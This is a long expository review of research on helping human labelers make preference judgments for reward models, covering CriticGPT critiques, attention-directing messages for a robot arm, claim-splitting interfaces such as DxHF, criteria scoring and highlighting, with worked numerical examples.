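OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, states that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time." The figure is the share of comparisons in which another labeler preferred the critique written with help. It doesn't measure how often people with help would pick the better of two responses. A labeler could write a more thorough critique of each response and still choose the worse one, for instance by giving too much weight to an invented bug.

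### Finding more bugs and inventing more

The more comments a critique contains, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false complaint. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques of the same code, 28 in their experiments, and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages commented on

Suppose a critique that comments on two passages scores 1.0 and one that comments on five scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher, at 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one scores higher, at 1.7 to 1.4. Developers can therefore make the critic more thorough by raising the bonus, without retraining it, but it will also make more false complaints. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best preference labels, because collecting a separate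 set of training data at each setting was too expensive.

The best setting depends on how well labelers can reject false complaints. In this invented example, 20 of 100 responses have a serious fault, and labelers rely on the critic to find it.

| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty responses flagged (out of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Sound responses flagged (out of 80) | 4 | 24 |
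| Misjudged responses if labelers accept every flag | 12 | 26 |
| Misjudged responses if labelers reject three-quarters of false flags | 9 | 8 |

In this example, the thorough critic is better only if labelers accept fewer than 30% of its false flags. Which critic is better also depends on how many responses are sound. Both test sets in McAleese and colleagues' main comparisons consisted of code with known bugs, so the results don't measure how often CriticGPT would convince labelers that correct code has bugs.

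One critique in the paper could do this. The critique was of Python functions that used the PyCryptodome library to encrypt and decrypt text. CriticGPT correctly flagged that the program threw away a code that would reveal whether anyone had tampered with the encrypted message. It also criticized the program for importing the library as "Crypto" instead of its "preferred" name, "Cryptodome".

McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this program is invented, but they don't say which. It is most likely the complaint about the name, because the standard PyCryptodome package does use "Crypto", while "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate version of the library. A labeler who believed the critique might prefer a response that used "Cryptodome", even though that code would fail for a user who had installed only the standard package. The false complaint is worded as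 specifically and confidently as the true one, and it mentions a real risk of confusion with an older library. A labeler could find the import line immediately and still not know whether the complaint was right.

### Whether critiques improve the choice

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles a preference query with a known answer. Labelers saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed them, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

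Critiques could still help. The experiment used an early critic and a single critique per solution, without the search for better ones. The researchers had also needed many attempts to get correct solutions to problems this hard, so the critic may have been too weak to spot the bugs in the failed attempts. But together with the weak effect of model-written critiques on comparisons in 2022, the result suggests that critiques that help people list faults may not help them much in choosing between answers.

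Another of their results looks more favorable. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one labeler had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second labeler who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

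The difference could have arisen because CriticGPT selected answers that were worse than average, helped reviewers see faults they would have missed, or persuaded them to mark down good answers. A developer could separate these effects by having some people review the flagged answers without the critiques and asking experts to settle the disagreements. If the critic mainly selects bad answers, developers could use it to decide which answers to review again, without showing labelers its critiques. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers "sometimes" make labeling mistakes after seeing critiques that describe invented problems.

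Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how critiques affect what people look for. They inserted 48 faults into short programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carry out 72 reviews. For each review, the developer either worked alone, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from one that correctly listed every inserted fault. The researchers wrote this last kind themselves but told developers that an AI had produced it.

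Developers given GPT-4's reviews kept 89% of the issues in them. They mostly looked at the parts of the program that the review mentioned, whereas people working alone commented on a much wider variety of places. They found more minor faults than people working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. Neither kind of review saved time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

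The experiment was small, and the task was to write a review, not to choose between responses. But it suggests how a critique could lead labelers to make the same mistakes even when everything in it is true. If several labelers read the same list of minor faults in response A, each would have a valid reason for marking A down, but they may all overlook a serious fault that the list omits.

A shared critique, like a shared verdict, can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper based on one AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are far too few to establish a general effect.

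### What laboratories have reported since

In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its process for collecting preference labels. AI labs have published little since then about how AI critiques affect labelers. The closest follow-up, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), concerns software engineers and describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex models. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice," but they don't say whether labelers ever used it.

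The new reviewer can read the whole collection of code that a change belongs to and run programs. In human evaluations, these abilities helped GPT-5 find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and further training improved the results. The team chose to let it miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Their rule for deciding whether a comment is worth showing is to compare its expected benefit with its expected costs:

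value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If checking takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. For a labeler, the main harm from a false alarm would be a wrong label, which could affect the trained model without anyone noticing.

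Checking can take a long time even for experts. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that several times a comment on her own code had looked wrong, and she found out it was right only after an hour's work. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code they had not written and did not maintain. Labelers are usually in the same position, often with less experience and time.

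At OpenAI, engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were worth reading, but an engineer may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a correct comment about something unimportant. The company can also watch for later bugs, a kind of test that labelers' choices rarely get, and Trębacz and colleagues report fewer approved changes that needed fixing. The team also warns that engineers may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that code is safe, and Trębacz said in the talk that some people had already begun to do so.

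*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models whose labelers worked with notes that were closer to instructions than critiques. For each comparison, language models wrote notes on the qualities the user was looking for and how to judge the responses. Labelers checked and edited the notes and used them to verify preference labels.

These reports show that critics have improved, but not whether they help labelers choose better. Stronger critics should find more real faults and invent fewer, which would make their critiques safer to follow. But the responses they criticize are improving too, and the remaining faults may be harder for people to confirm. In OpenAI's tests, the code reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster when it had less computing time. Recchia and colleagues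 concluded from their experiments that it is hard to help people who can already see the answer of an AI that is usually right. Researchers could use current models to repeat the experiment with one correct and one faulty program, adding one group that sees no critiques and another that sees deliberately false ones. This would measure how much true critiques improve labelers' choices and how much convincing mistakes worsen them.

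## Telling the labeler what to attend to: a robot that explains its questions

A critique can be wrong about a response. A justification can instead just direct labelers' attention to something, such as the dates in two biographies. Labelers then have no verdict to copy, but they may pay less attention to everything the justification leaves out.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested messages like this with a robot arm learning to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, theirs used preference queries, and they measured how much a reward model learned from the answers. But the queries compared movements rather than text, and the researchers told participants what a good movement was.

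### Finding what the teacher neglected

A person can teach a robot by demonstration, for example by guiding its arm along the right path. From several demonstrations, software estimates how much the person cares about each *feature*, a measurable aspect of the path such as the tilt of a mug the robot is carrying or the mug's distance from a laptop. Someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The software can't tell from the paths whether this person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

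*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) had earlier introduced a way to find such features. Features that the teacher controls vary much less between demonstrations than those the teacher neglects. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the software compares each feature's variation with how much it varies in simulated paths that either pursue or ignore it. A language model also picks out the features that matter for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about an irrelevant apple on the table.

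In that earlier version, the robot named the neglected feature and asked for new demonstrations. The reminder was meant to distinguish people who had overlooked the feature from those who didn't care about it, since a teacher who still lets the distance vary after being reminded probably doesn't care about it. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations improved the learned reward on average only when people had received this message. When the robot only asked for more demonstrations, or first showed people how it currently moved, the new demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

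The later paper replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons, because people who struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again. The robot shows two paths and asks which one the person prefers. Its software keeps the estimates for well-taught features, discards those for neglected features and assumes that irrelevant features count for almost nothing. Merker and colleagues call these corrected starting estimates an *informed prior*. The software then looks for the pair of paths whose comparison should teach it the most, and that pair tends to differ in the neglected feature. The robot can also name that feature in a message and ask the person to focus on it.

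### Attention in the choice formula

Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a labeler picks A depends on the difference between the two scores. Merker and colleagues break this difference down by feature and give each feature an attention weight:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−D)

D = the sum, over all features, of attention × importance × (A's value − B's value)

The method gives every feature the same attention weight when there is no message. When a message names a feature, that feature keeps its weight and all the others get 0, so they have no effect on the choice, as if the labeler had not seen them.

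In an invented query with two features, path A keeps the mug more upright, scoring 9 out of 10 against 5 for path B. Path B stays farther from the laptop, scoring 7 against 3. Uprightness has an importance of 0.5 to the person answering, and distance from the laptop has an importance of 0.3.

Without a message, both attention weights are 1, so D = 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.8, and the person picks A 69% of the time. If the robot sends a message asking the person to focus on the laptop, the attention weight on uprightness becomes 0 and D = −1.2. The chance of picking A falls to 23%, although the person's values have not changed.

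The next table shows why this could help a robot that knows nothing about the person's attitude to the laptop.

| Person's attitude to the laptop | Picks A without the message | Picks A with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the mug kept away from it (importance 0.3) | 69% | 23% |
| Doesn't care (importance 0) | 88% | 50% |
| Wants the mug close to it (importance −0.3) | 96% | 77% |

A is the more likely answer in every row without the message, because the difference in tilt dominates the choice. Adding the message makes the more likely answer depend on what the person thinks about the laptop.

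The software has to interpret the answer using the same attention weights. Someone who picks B after reading the message has said only that they want more distance from the laptop. In this example, they would probably call A the better path overall. A reward model that used the ordinary formula would wrongly learn that they prefer B overall.

### The study with people

Twelve people each tried four versions of the system, which had the informed prior, the message, both, or neither. With each version they did two tasks, one where the robot had learned nothing reliable about the laptop and one where it had learned nothing reliable about keeping away from a person. Each task had ten queries, so each person answered 80. For each query, they watched two simulated paths side by side, replayed them as often as they liked, and clicked the one they preferred.

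Before each version, the researchers reminded participants of four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from the person. The message said that the robot was uncertain about one of the two distances and added, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories."

| Measure | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Quality of the learned reward after ten queries | Better (p < 0.001) |
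| Ease of choosing | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding what the queries were for | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | Fell from about 25 to 17 (p = 0.002) |
| "Expression" | No significant change (p = 0.113) |
| Ranking of the four versions | No significant preference (p = 0.231) |

The researchers evaluated the learned reward by using it to pick the best paths from a test set and scoring those paths against the true goals. The message and the informed prior each helped about equally on their own, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

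Merker and colleagues use "expression" to mean how well people felt they could convey what the robot needed to learn. But they measured it with two survey questions about whether the queries covered important parts of the task and whether they were wasted on things that didn't matter. A message that singles out one goal out of four gives people little reason to think the queries cover more of the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether people felt able to express themselves.

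There may be no clear favorite because the sample was small, since both versions with the message had better average ranks (2.1 and 2.2) than both versions without it (2.8 and 3.0). Participants' comments also suggest that their preferences really differed. One said teaching the robot was "definitely easier" with a hint about where it was unsure. Another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and a third liked balancing the features without guidance.

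The study's main limitation is that the researchers supplied the goals. Every participant knew that the mug should stay away from the laptop, so one told to focus on the laptop could answer correctly by choosing the path that stayed farther from it. The experiment shows that a message helps people apply one of several goals they have been given, but not that it helps them work out what they want, as a labeler must when comparing two essays or two pieces of advice.

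The message also always named the right feature. A simulated teacher, not the participants, had supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers told the software which feature that teacher had ignored. The study therefore can't show what happens when a message directs people to the wrong feature, the equivalent of a wrong verdict in the earlier experiments. In simulations, when the software mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good estimate and did worse until people's answers had replaced it.

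It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from people's attention. In the method the paper describes, showing the message also changes how the software chooses queries and interprets answers, because both steps use the attention weights. Researchers could isolate the effect on people by giving two groups identical queries, showing only one group the message, and comparing how well each group's answers fit the goals.

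### Why explained queries fell behind

Merker and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program answered the queries in place of a person. The informed prior beat the standard method by 13% after five queries and 11% after ten. When the teacher had neglected one feature, adding messages to the informed prior made the learned reward peak after a few queries and then decline. When the teacher had neglected two, the messages made little difference. Adding messages to the standard method made the reward plateau below the level it reached without them.

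According to the researchers, this happens because answers to these queries carry no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. Suppose the true importance of uprightness is 0.8 and that of distance from the laptop is 0.6. The method requires the squares of the importance values to add up to no more than 1, and these add up to exactly 1 (0.64 + 0.36). The robot starts with the right value for uprightness and 0 for the laptop. As people keep choosing paths that avoid the laptop, the estimate for the laptop rises. If it overshoots to 0.8, uprightness can be no higher than 0.6, and the robot will tilt the mug too much to stay away from the laptop. More queries about the laptop alone can't reveal this mistake, because the software assumes that tilt had no influence on the answers.

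The simulations probably make messages look worse than they are. Without a message, the simulated person considered every feature, so a message could only remove information. Real people overlook things, which may be why messages still helped them after ten queries. Real people may also follow the instruction less strictly than the simulated person, who ignored everything except the named feature when given a message.

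Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the message once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but they have not tested when to broaden it or whether the change would confuse people. The same problem would arise with chatbot responses. Labelers who focus only on dates can reveal that they dislike wrong ones, but a developer would still need ordinary queries to learn how labelers weigh a wrong date against livelier writing.

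### Highlighting features without setting goals

An older experiment, reported in *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), let people choose their own priorities. In it, 42 people compared 105 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can into a bin. Half of the participants saw only the videos. The other half could also replay key moments, such as collisions, and saw charts of the feature on which each of the arm's paths was most unusual. The charts did not recommend a path or tell people which features should matter.

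Ten pairs appeared a second time. People with the extra information repeated their earlier choice 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those without it. They also took 39% longer, about 31 minutes instead of 22.

Interviews suggest that, of the 21 people in the unaided group, 18 had not considered how much power the robot used, 14 how hard it pressed on things, and 8 the angle between the gripper and the can. Power and force are hard or impossible to judge from a video, so the charts gave labelers information as well as directing their attention.

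The higher consistency is only weak evidence of better labels. The aided group also saw pairs in a different order and got a message after each repeated pair, either praising their consistency or suggesting a rest. Since the charts depended on the paths, people presumably saw the same charts when a pair was repeated, which could inflate consistency as a repeated verdict can. Lyu and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model and test whether the labels were better.

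### Changing the rule people use

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people decide as well as what they notice. A reward model depends on an assumption about how people choose, and its estimates of their preferences will be wrong if they choose in some other way. The team tried to make people's choices fit the assumption, whereas researchers usually look for a more realistic one.

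Participants learned a simple game in which a van crosses a grid, paying for fuel, collecting coins worth one point each and earning 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short drives. Suppose one van picks up a coin while driving away from the destination, and the other drives straight toward the destination without finding any coins. People who judge by *partial return*, the points so far, will prefer the first van, while those who judge by *regret* will prefer the second. Regret measures how far a drive falls short of the best available decisions, so it favors the van that can still reach the higher final score.

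The researchers tried three interventions. The first displayed the relevant figure beside each drive, without telling people to use it. The second used practice and feedback to train people to calculate the figure and base their choices on it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that hinted at a rule. The table shows how often choices matched each rule without and with the intervention.

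| Intervention | Points so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The groups that saw the figures had about 40 people each, and the others had nine or ten. The two small declines were not significant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training in the more complicated rule left people too tired to apply it to a new game.

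Displaying a number changed many people's choices, even though nobody told them to use it. The wording of the question had weaker and less predictable effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards judging by points so far, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards a different one.

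Choices that fit the assumed rule usually produced a better reward model. But when people had learned to judge by the points scored so far, their choices in the same game produced a worse reward model than those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of that rule, under which several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well. Getting labelers to follow a rule therefore helps only if the rule is a good one to learn from.

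### Does directing attention change the preference?

A message that changes which option people choose may be creating the preference the developer wants to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research suggesting that people hold many considerations about a topic and answer according to whichever are prominent when someone asks. A message that names the laptop makes that consideration prominent.

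Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that their interventions change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. They have some evidence for this. If the interventions had simply taught people the game's scoring better, their choices should have fit both rules more closely, but on the whole the choices moved towards the rule the researchers were promoting.

This answer works for the game because the scoring doesn't depend on the players. A person asked which of two poems is better has no such score, so it is harder to separate their preference from how they express it. Even in the game, people trained to judge by points scored so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in the other rule, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. A labeler may therefore follow a message without endorsing it.

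Merker and colleagues' attention weights offer a different kind of partial answer. Because their software asked about the laptop, it treats the reply as a judgment about the laptop rather than an overall one. But this works only if people do as the message asks. If someone still weighs the tilt of the mug, as the participant who liked balancing the features may have done, the software will attribute the whole choice to the laptop.

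The message may also lead people who had no view about a feature to think it matters. Participants could click only "Prefer A" or "Prefer B", so they couldn't say that the distance made no difference. Someone who didn't care might pick the safer-looking path every time, and the software would record a preference that the message had created. The study couldn't detect this because the researchers had told everyone to care about the laptop.

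The language model that filters the features introduces another bias, because it is prompted to judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary. A person with unusual priorities might never get a question about them.

Leaving out the message doesn't make a query neutral, though. Labelers without guidance still respond to whatever stands out, which in a chatbot's answer might be its length or confident tone. In Lyu and colleagues' study, participants without help overlooked features that other people considered. Directing attention seems easiest to defend when it reminds labelers of something they would want to take into account.

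Developers could test for this using two signs of a genuine preference that Ghafouri and colleagues list, stability over time and across different wordings. They could repeat a query a few days later without the message, or with a message that names all the relevant features. If labelers keep their choice, the original message probably reminded them of something they care about. If they switch to what they would have chosen without it, the message's effect was only temporary.

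Another option is to have people explain their choices instead. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which features mattered to their choice and infer that the features they don't mention didn't matter. This avoids suggesting to people what should matter, but it can't help them notice something they have overlooked.

Applying the robot's method to chatbot responses would also require a different reward model. The robot had a short list of features that software could measure, whereas an ordinary reward model gives a whole response one score. Suppose a labeler is asked to focus on how engaging the two answers about Marie Curie are, and picks response B despite its wrong date. Standard training would treat B as the better answer overall. To use the label correctly, the developer would need a separate score for engagement, which means splitting the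 judgment into parts before asking about any of them.

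## Splitting long responses into claims and criteria

To compare two long responses, a labeler has to find where they differ, judge each difference and decide how much it matters. Developers can make this easier by splitting the responses into short statements, or by splitting the question of which is better into criteria such as logic and readability. Neither method requires showing labelers a verdict, but whoever picks the statements or criteria can still influence the choice.

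### How a pair looks in DxHF

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interface for ordinary preference queries. The labeler first sees two responses side by side. When the labeler clicks a "decompose" button, the responses move to the edges of the screen and two lists of claims open between them.

GPT-4o splits each response into claims, one sentence at a time. For example, it splits a sentence about an actor's career into four claims, including "He has acting roles" and "He has written two short films". A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the user's request, and the interface shows less relevant claims in a lighter gray. Software then links claims with similar meanings across the two lists, and GPT-4o writes a keyword for each link.

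For the Nobel Prize question, a labeler might see something like this invented example:

| Response A | Keyword | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize | First winner | Curie became the first woman to win a Nobel Prize |
| She won in 1903 | Year | She won in 1911 |
| She shared the physics prize | | She had left Warsaw for Paris (gray) |
| | | She boiled ore in a leaky shed (gray) |

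Hovering over "Year" highlights both dates and the sentences they came from. The labeler will almost certainly notice the conflict, but still has to find out which date is right. The gray claims come from the passages that made B livelier, but the list loses most of that liveliness.

### A simulation with artificial labelers

Shi and colleagues first simulated labelers on 50 response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They chose responses of at least five sentences, kept the two in each pair within 30 words of each other, and left out topics that need special knowledge, such as cooking. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of either each whole response or each of its claims separately. The researchers then multiplied the difference between the two responses' scores by a number, β, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the result into a choice.

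A higher β makes the simulated labeler pick the higher-scoring response more reliably, and at 0 the choice is random. When β was below 2, all the versions that used claims were more accurate than judging whole responses. The version that used both relevance and links was the most accurate throughout.

Part of this advantage may arise because the paper's formulas add the claims' scores, although its text describes averaging them. Suppose two whole responses score 0.8 and 0.7. With β at 1, the simulated labeler picks the better one 52% of the time. If each response has ten claims with those same average scores, the totals are 8 and 7, and the labeler picks the better one 73% of the time with no new information. This wouldn't explain an advantage at high values of β, where the labeler nearly always picks the higher score anyway.

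### The study with 160 people

In the main study, 160 online workers each judged ten pairs, five in DxHF and five in a plain side-by-side view. They matched the reference label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 people who rated their certainty below 5 out of 5. That fits the idea that splitting helps people who are unsure. But people gave these ratings after using the interface, so the interface may have affected who counted as uncertain.

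With only ten pairs, a 47-point change on one of them would produce the entire 4.7-point gain, if each pair appeared equally often in both interfaces. The significance test accounts for differences between people but not between pairs, so another ten pairs might give a different result. Shi and colleagues report that they varied the order of the two interfaces, but not whether they swapped the pairs between interfaces. If they didn't, one interface may have had the five easier pairs.

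A further test with 36 people compared the full interface with two reduced versions. Each person judged three pairs in each version, giving 108 judgments per version.

| Version | Matched the reference label | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without fading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

The usefulness ratings differed significantly, but the gap in accuracy between the best and worst versions was four judgments. Nobody saw plain text, or claims with neither links nor fading, so the test can't show whether splitting the text helps by itself.

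### What a five-point gain means

Shi and colleagues describe their reference labels as the most popular votes, but Bai and colleagues described a process in which one labeler made each choice. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from 25% in *RLTHF* (2025) to 39% in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). The gain therefore means that people using DxHF agreed with an earlier worker on about one more comparison out of 21.

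The true improvement could be larger than the measured one. Suppose a quarter of the reference labels are wrong, and participants' mistakes are unrelated to the original labelers'. A labeler who is right 73% of the time will then match the reference 61.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27), and one who is right 83% of the time will match it 66.5% of the time. On these assumptions, the measured gain of 5 points reflects a real gain of about 10.

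These assumptions may not hold. If 39% of the labels were wrong and mistakes were unrelated, even a perfect labeler would match only 61% of them, and participants did better than that in both interfaces. Either the ten pairs have better labels than the rest of the collection, or participants made some of the same mistakes as the original labelers. In the second case, DxHF may partly have moved people toward those mistakes. Experts could relabel the ten pairs in an hour or two to find out which explanation is right.

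If the gain is real, it takes fairly little time. In OpenAI's summarization project, using three labelers instead of one raised agreement with researchers by about 5 points. The two gains are not directly comparable, but 18 seconds is probably much less than the time two more people would need to read both responses.

The selection of pairs also limits what the result covers. The researchers excluded pairs whose responses differed greatly in length, which often divides labelers, and questions that need expertise, where labelers may most need help. They write that DxHF suits factual or practical comparisons but not judgments of the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. A participant similarly warned that people might analyze the claims without reading the text as a whole.

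### Scoring criteria before choosing

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) is mainly about reward models, but it includes a small experiment with people that split the question labelers answered instead of the responses. Quan randomly divided 200 pairs of responses to writing requests into two groups. For one group, three labelers chose the better response in each pair. For the other, they first judged five criteria (fit with the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content, and logic) and then gave an overall preference.

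Labelers agreed on the overall preference about 5 points more often when they had judged the criteria first. They worked only about 10% more slowly, because they spent most of their time understanding the requests and responses. They also agreed more about the separate criteria than about the direct choices in the first group of pairs.

The two groups contained different pairs, so one may have had more close calls. With 100 pairs in each group and agreement of around 70%, a 5-point gap is roughly one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The experiment also had no reference label, and agreement can rise while accuracy falls if labelers share a wrong verdict. Labelers couldn't have been copying a model's verdict, though, because the experiment didn't show them one.

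Agreement may have risen because the criteria made people notice more. A labeler who has to judge how well a story fits the user's intent may realize that it ignores half the request. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar benefit in research on hate speech. People had agreed poorly when they answered one overall question about each comment (a kappa of 0.175), so the researchers split the question in two. When given the overall question, GPT tended to mark comments as anti-immigrant if they combined words about immigration with a negative tone. Splitting the question reduced this error, and GPT's average agreement with human labels across topics rose from 74% to 79%.

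But agreement can also rise because people are answering a narrower question. Suppose one poem is clearer and more logical, and another has a line that some readers can't forget. If readers were simply asked which poem is better, they might split evenly. If they first judged both on Quan's five criteria, which don't include originality, most might add up their answers and choose the clearer poem. They would agree more without any change in taste, and a reward model trained on their labels would undervalue memorable lines.

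Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having other people judge the same pairs with plenty of time and no criteria. If the criteria help labelers notice things they care about, their choices should move closer to those of the careful readers. If labelers agree more only with others who used the same criteria, the criteria have probably changed what they are judging.

### Where the model can steer the labeler

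Quan's labelers could see all five criteria and disagree with them, whereas the models in DxHF make many smaller decisions that labelers may never notice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the interface could introduce bias through the model that chooses which points to highlight. To limit this, they keep the claims in their original order by default and leave the full text available, but they don't report how much of it people read.

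The model can influence labelers through the claims it extracts. DxHF's instructions to GPT-4o include a sample sentence about what a driver must do, with four claims as the expected output. The claims leave out the opening "That's why", which linked the sentence to the previous one. Two of them also make almost the same point, that the driver must have ideas about what to do, so that point takes up twice the space. A labeler who read only claims like these could miss a gap in the reasoning or mistake a repetitive response for a substantive one.

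Some researchers have measured what is lost when text is split into claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) check whether claims follow from the source, cover everything verifiable in it, and keep the necessary context. In one example, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles becomes "John Smith supports government regulations", although Smith might oppose regulation in other areas. They test whether missing context matters by fact-checking the claim with and without it and seeing if the verdict changes. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people counted the claims that a model had left out. Their counts correlated at 0.58, so people can detect omissions but don't fully agree on them.

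Splitting a response can also change its wording. Shi and colleagues try to make GPT-4o use only words from the response, but say that it sometimes adds or changes a few, which they think has little effect on comparisons. Models change more when they have more freedom over the wording. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries by four older models changed the overall sentiment of news interviews and product reviews in about 22% of cases. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Splitting a sentence leaves less room for such changes than summarizing a whole text, so DxHF's rate is probably lower. But Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, suggests that future interfaces could have models summarize long outputs and mark possible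 problems, which would give models back much of this freedom.

The evidence about emphasis is more direct because researchers have tested its effect on people. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had 63 students check a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some students saw colored highlights that the model had added to link its answer to facts in the question, while others saw the same answers without highlights.

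| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

The highlights contained no new information, yet they made students accept far more wrong answers. By a rough calculation, the harm is about 2.6 standard errors from zero and the benefit less than one, so the evidence for the harm is much stronger. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. In DxHF, by contrast, a separate model chooses what to emphasize in both responses, so the emphasis is less likely to be chosen to make either one look right.

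Misleading highlights can reduce accuracy even when they aren't used to support an answer. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied the quality of highlights while online workers sorted research abstracts and product reviews. Good highlights saved time, up to 44% in one demanding version, but did not clearly improve accuracy. When workers had to decide whether a study involved technology for social interaction, their F1 score was 0.72 without highlights and 0.74 with good ones. On abstracts with misleading highlights, it fell to between 0.18 and 0.55. The score was 0.18 when a third of the abstracts had useful highlights and 0.33 when none did, perhaps because workers in the second group had learned to ignore the highlights.

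In DxHF, the equivalent mistake would be to fade a claim that should have decided the comparison. The relevance score measures how closely a claim relates to the request, not whether it is true or important. If a user asks for a quick way to clean a bathroom, a warning not to mix two products may score lower than a tip about scrubbing.

None of these experiments measured whether a model's selection or emphasis changes which of two responses people prefer. Shi and colleagues came closest by including a version without fading, but they counted matches with the reference labels and did not examine which kinds of response gained from the fading. Researchers could test this by showing several groups the same pair of responses, fading different claims for each group, and checking whether the groups' preferences differed.

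## Asking labelers for their own reasons

In most of the designs described so far, a model determines what labelers read or notice. Developers can reduce that influence by having labelers write the reasons themselves and using a model only to generate questions, if at all. Wang and colleagues required labelers to explain every choice in 10 to 50 words, without help from a model.

People may form a preference only when someone asks for it, and they can write convincing reasons for a choice they never made. Developers might therefore be wrong to hope that explaining a choice makes people think harder about it, or that the explanations show whether they did.

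### Preferences that form during questioning

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that research supports the view that people often build a preference while answering. He illustrates this with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One says, "I call them as I see them," another says, "I call them as they are," and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first two stand for the view that people have settled preferences, which they report more or less accurately, and the third stands for the view Slovic defends.

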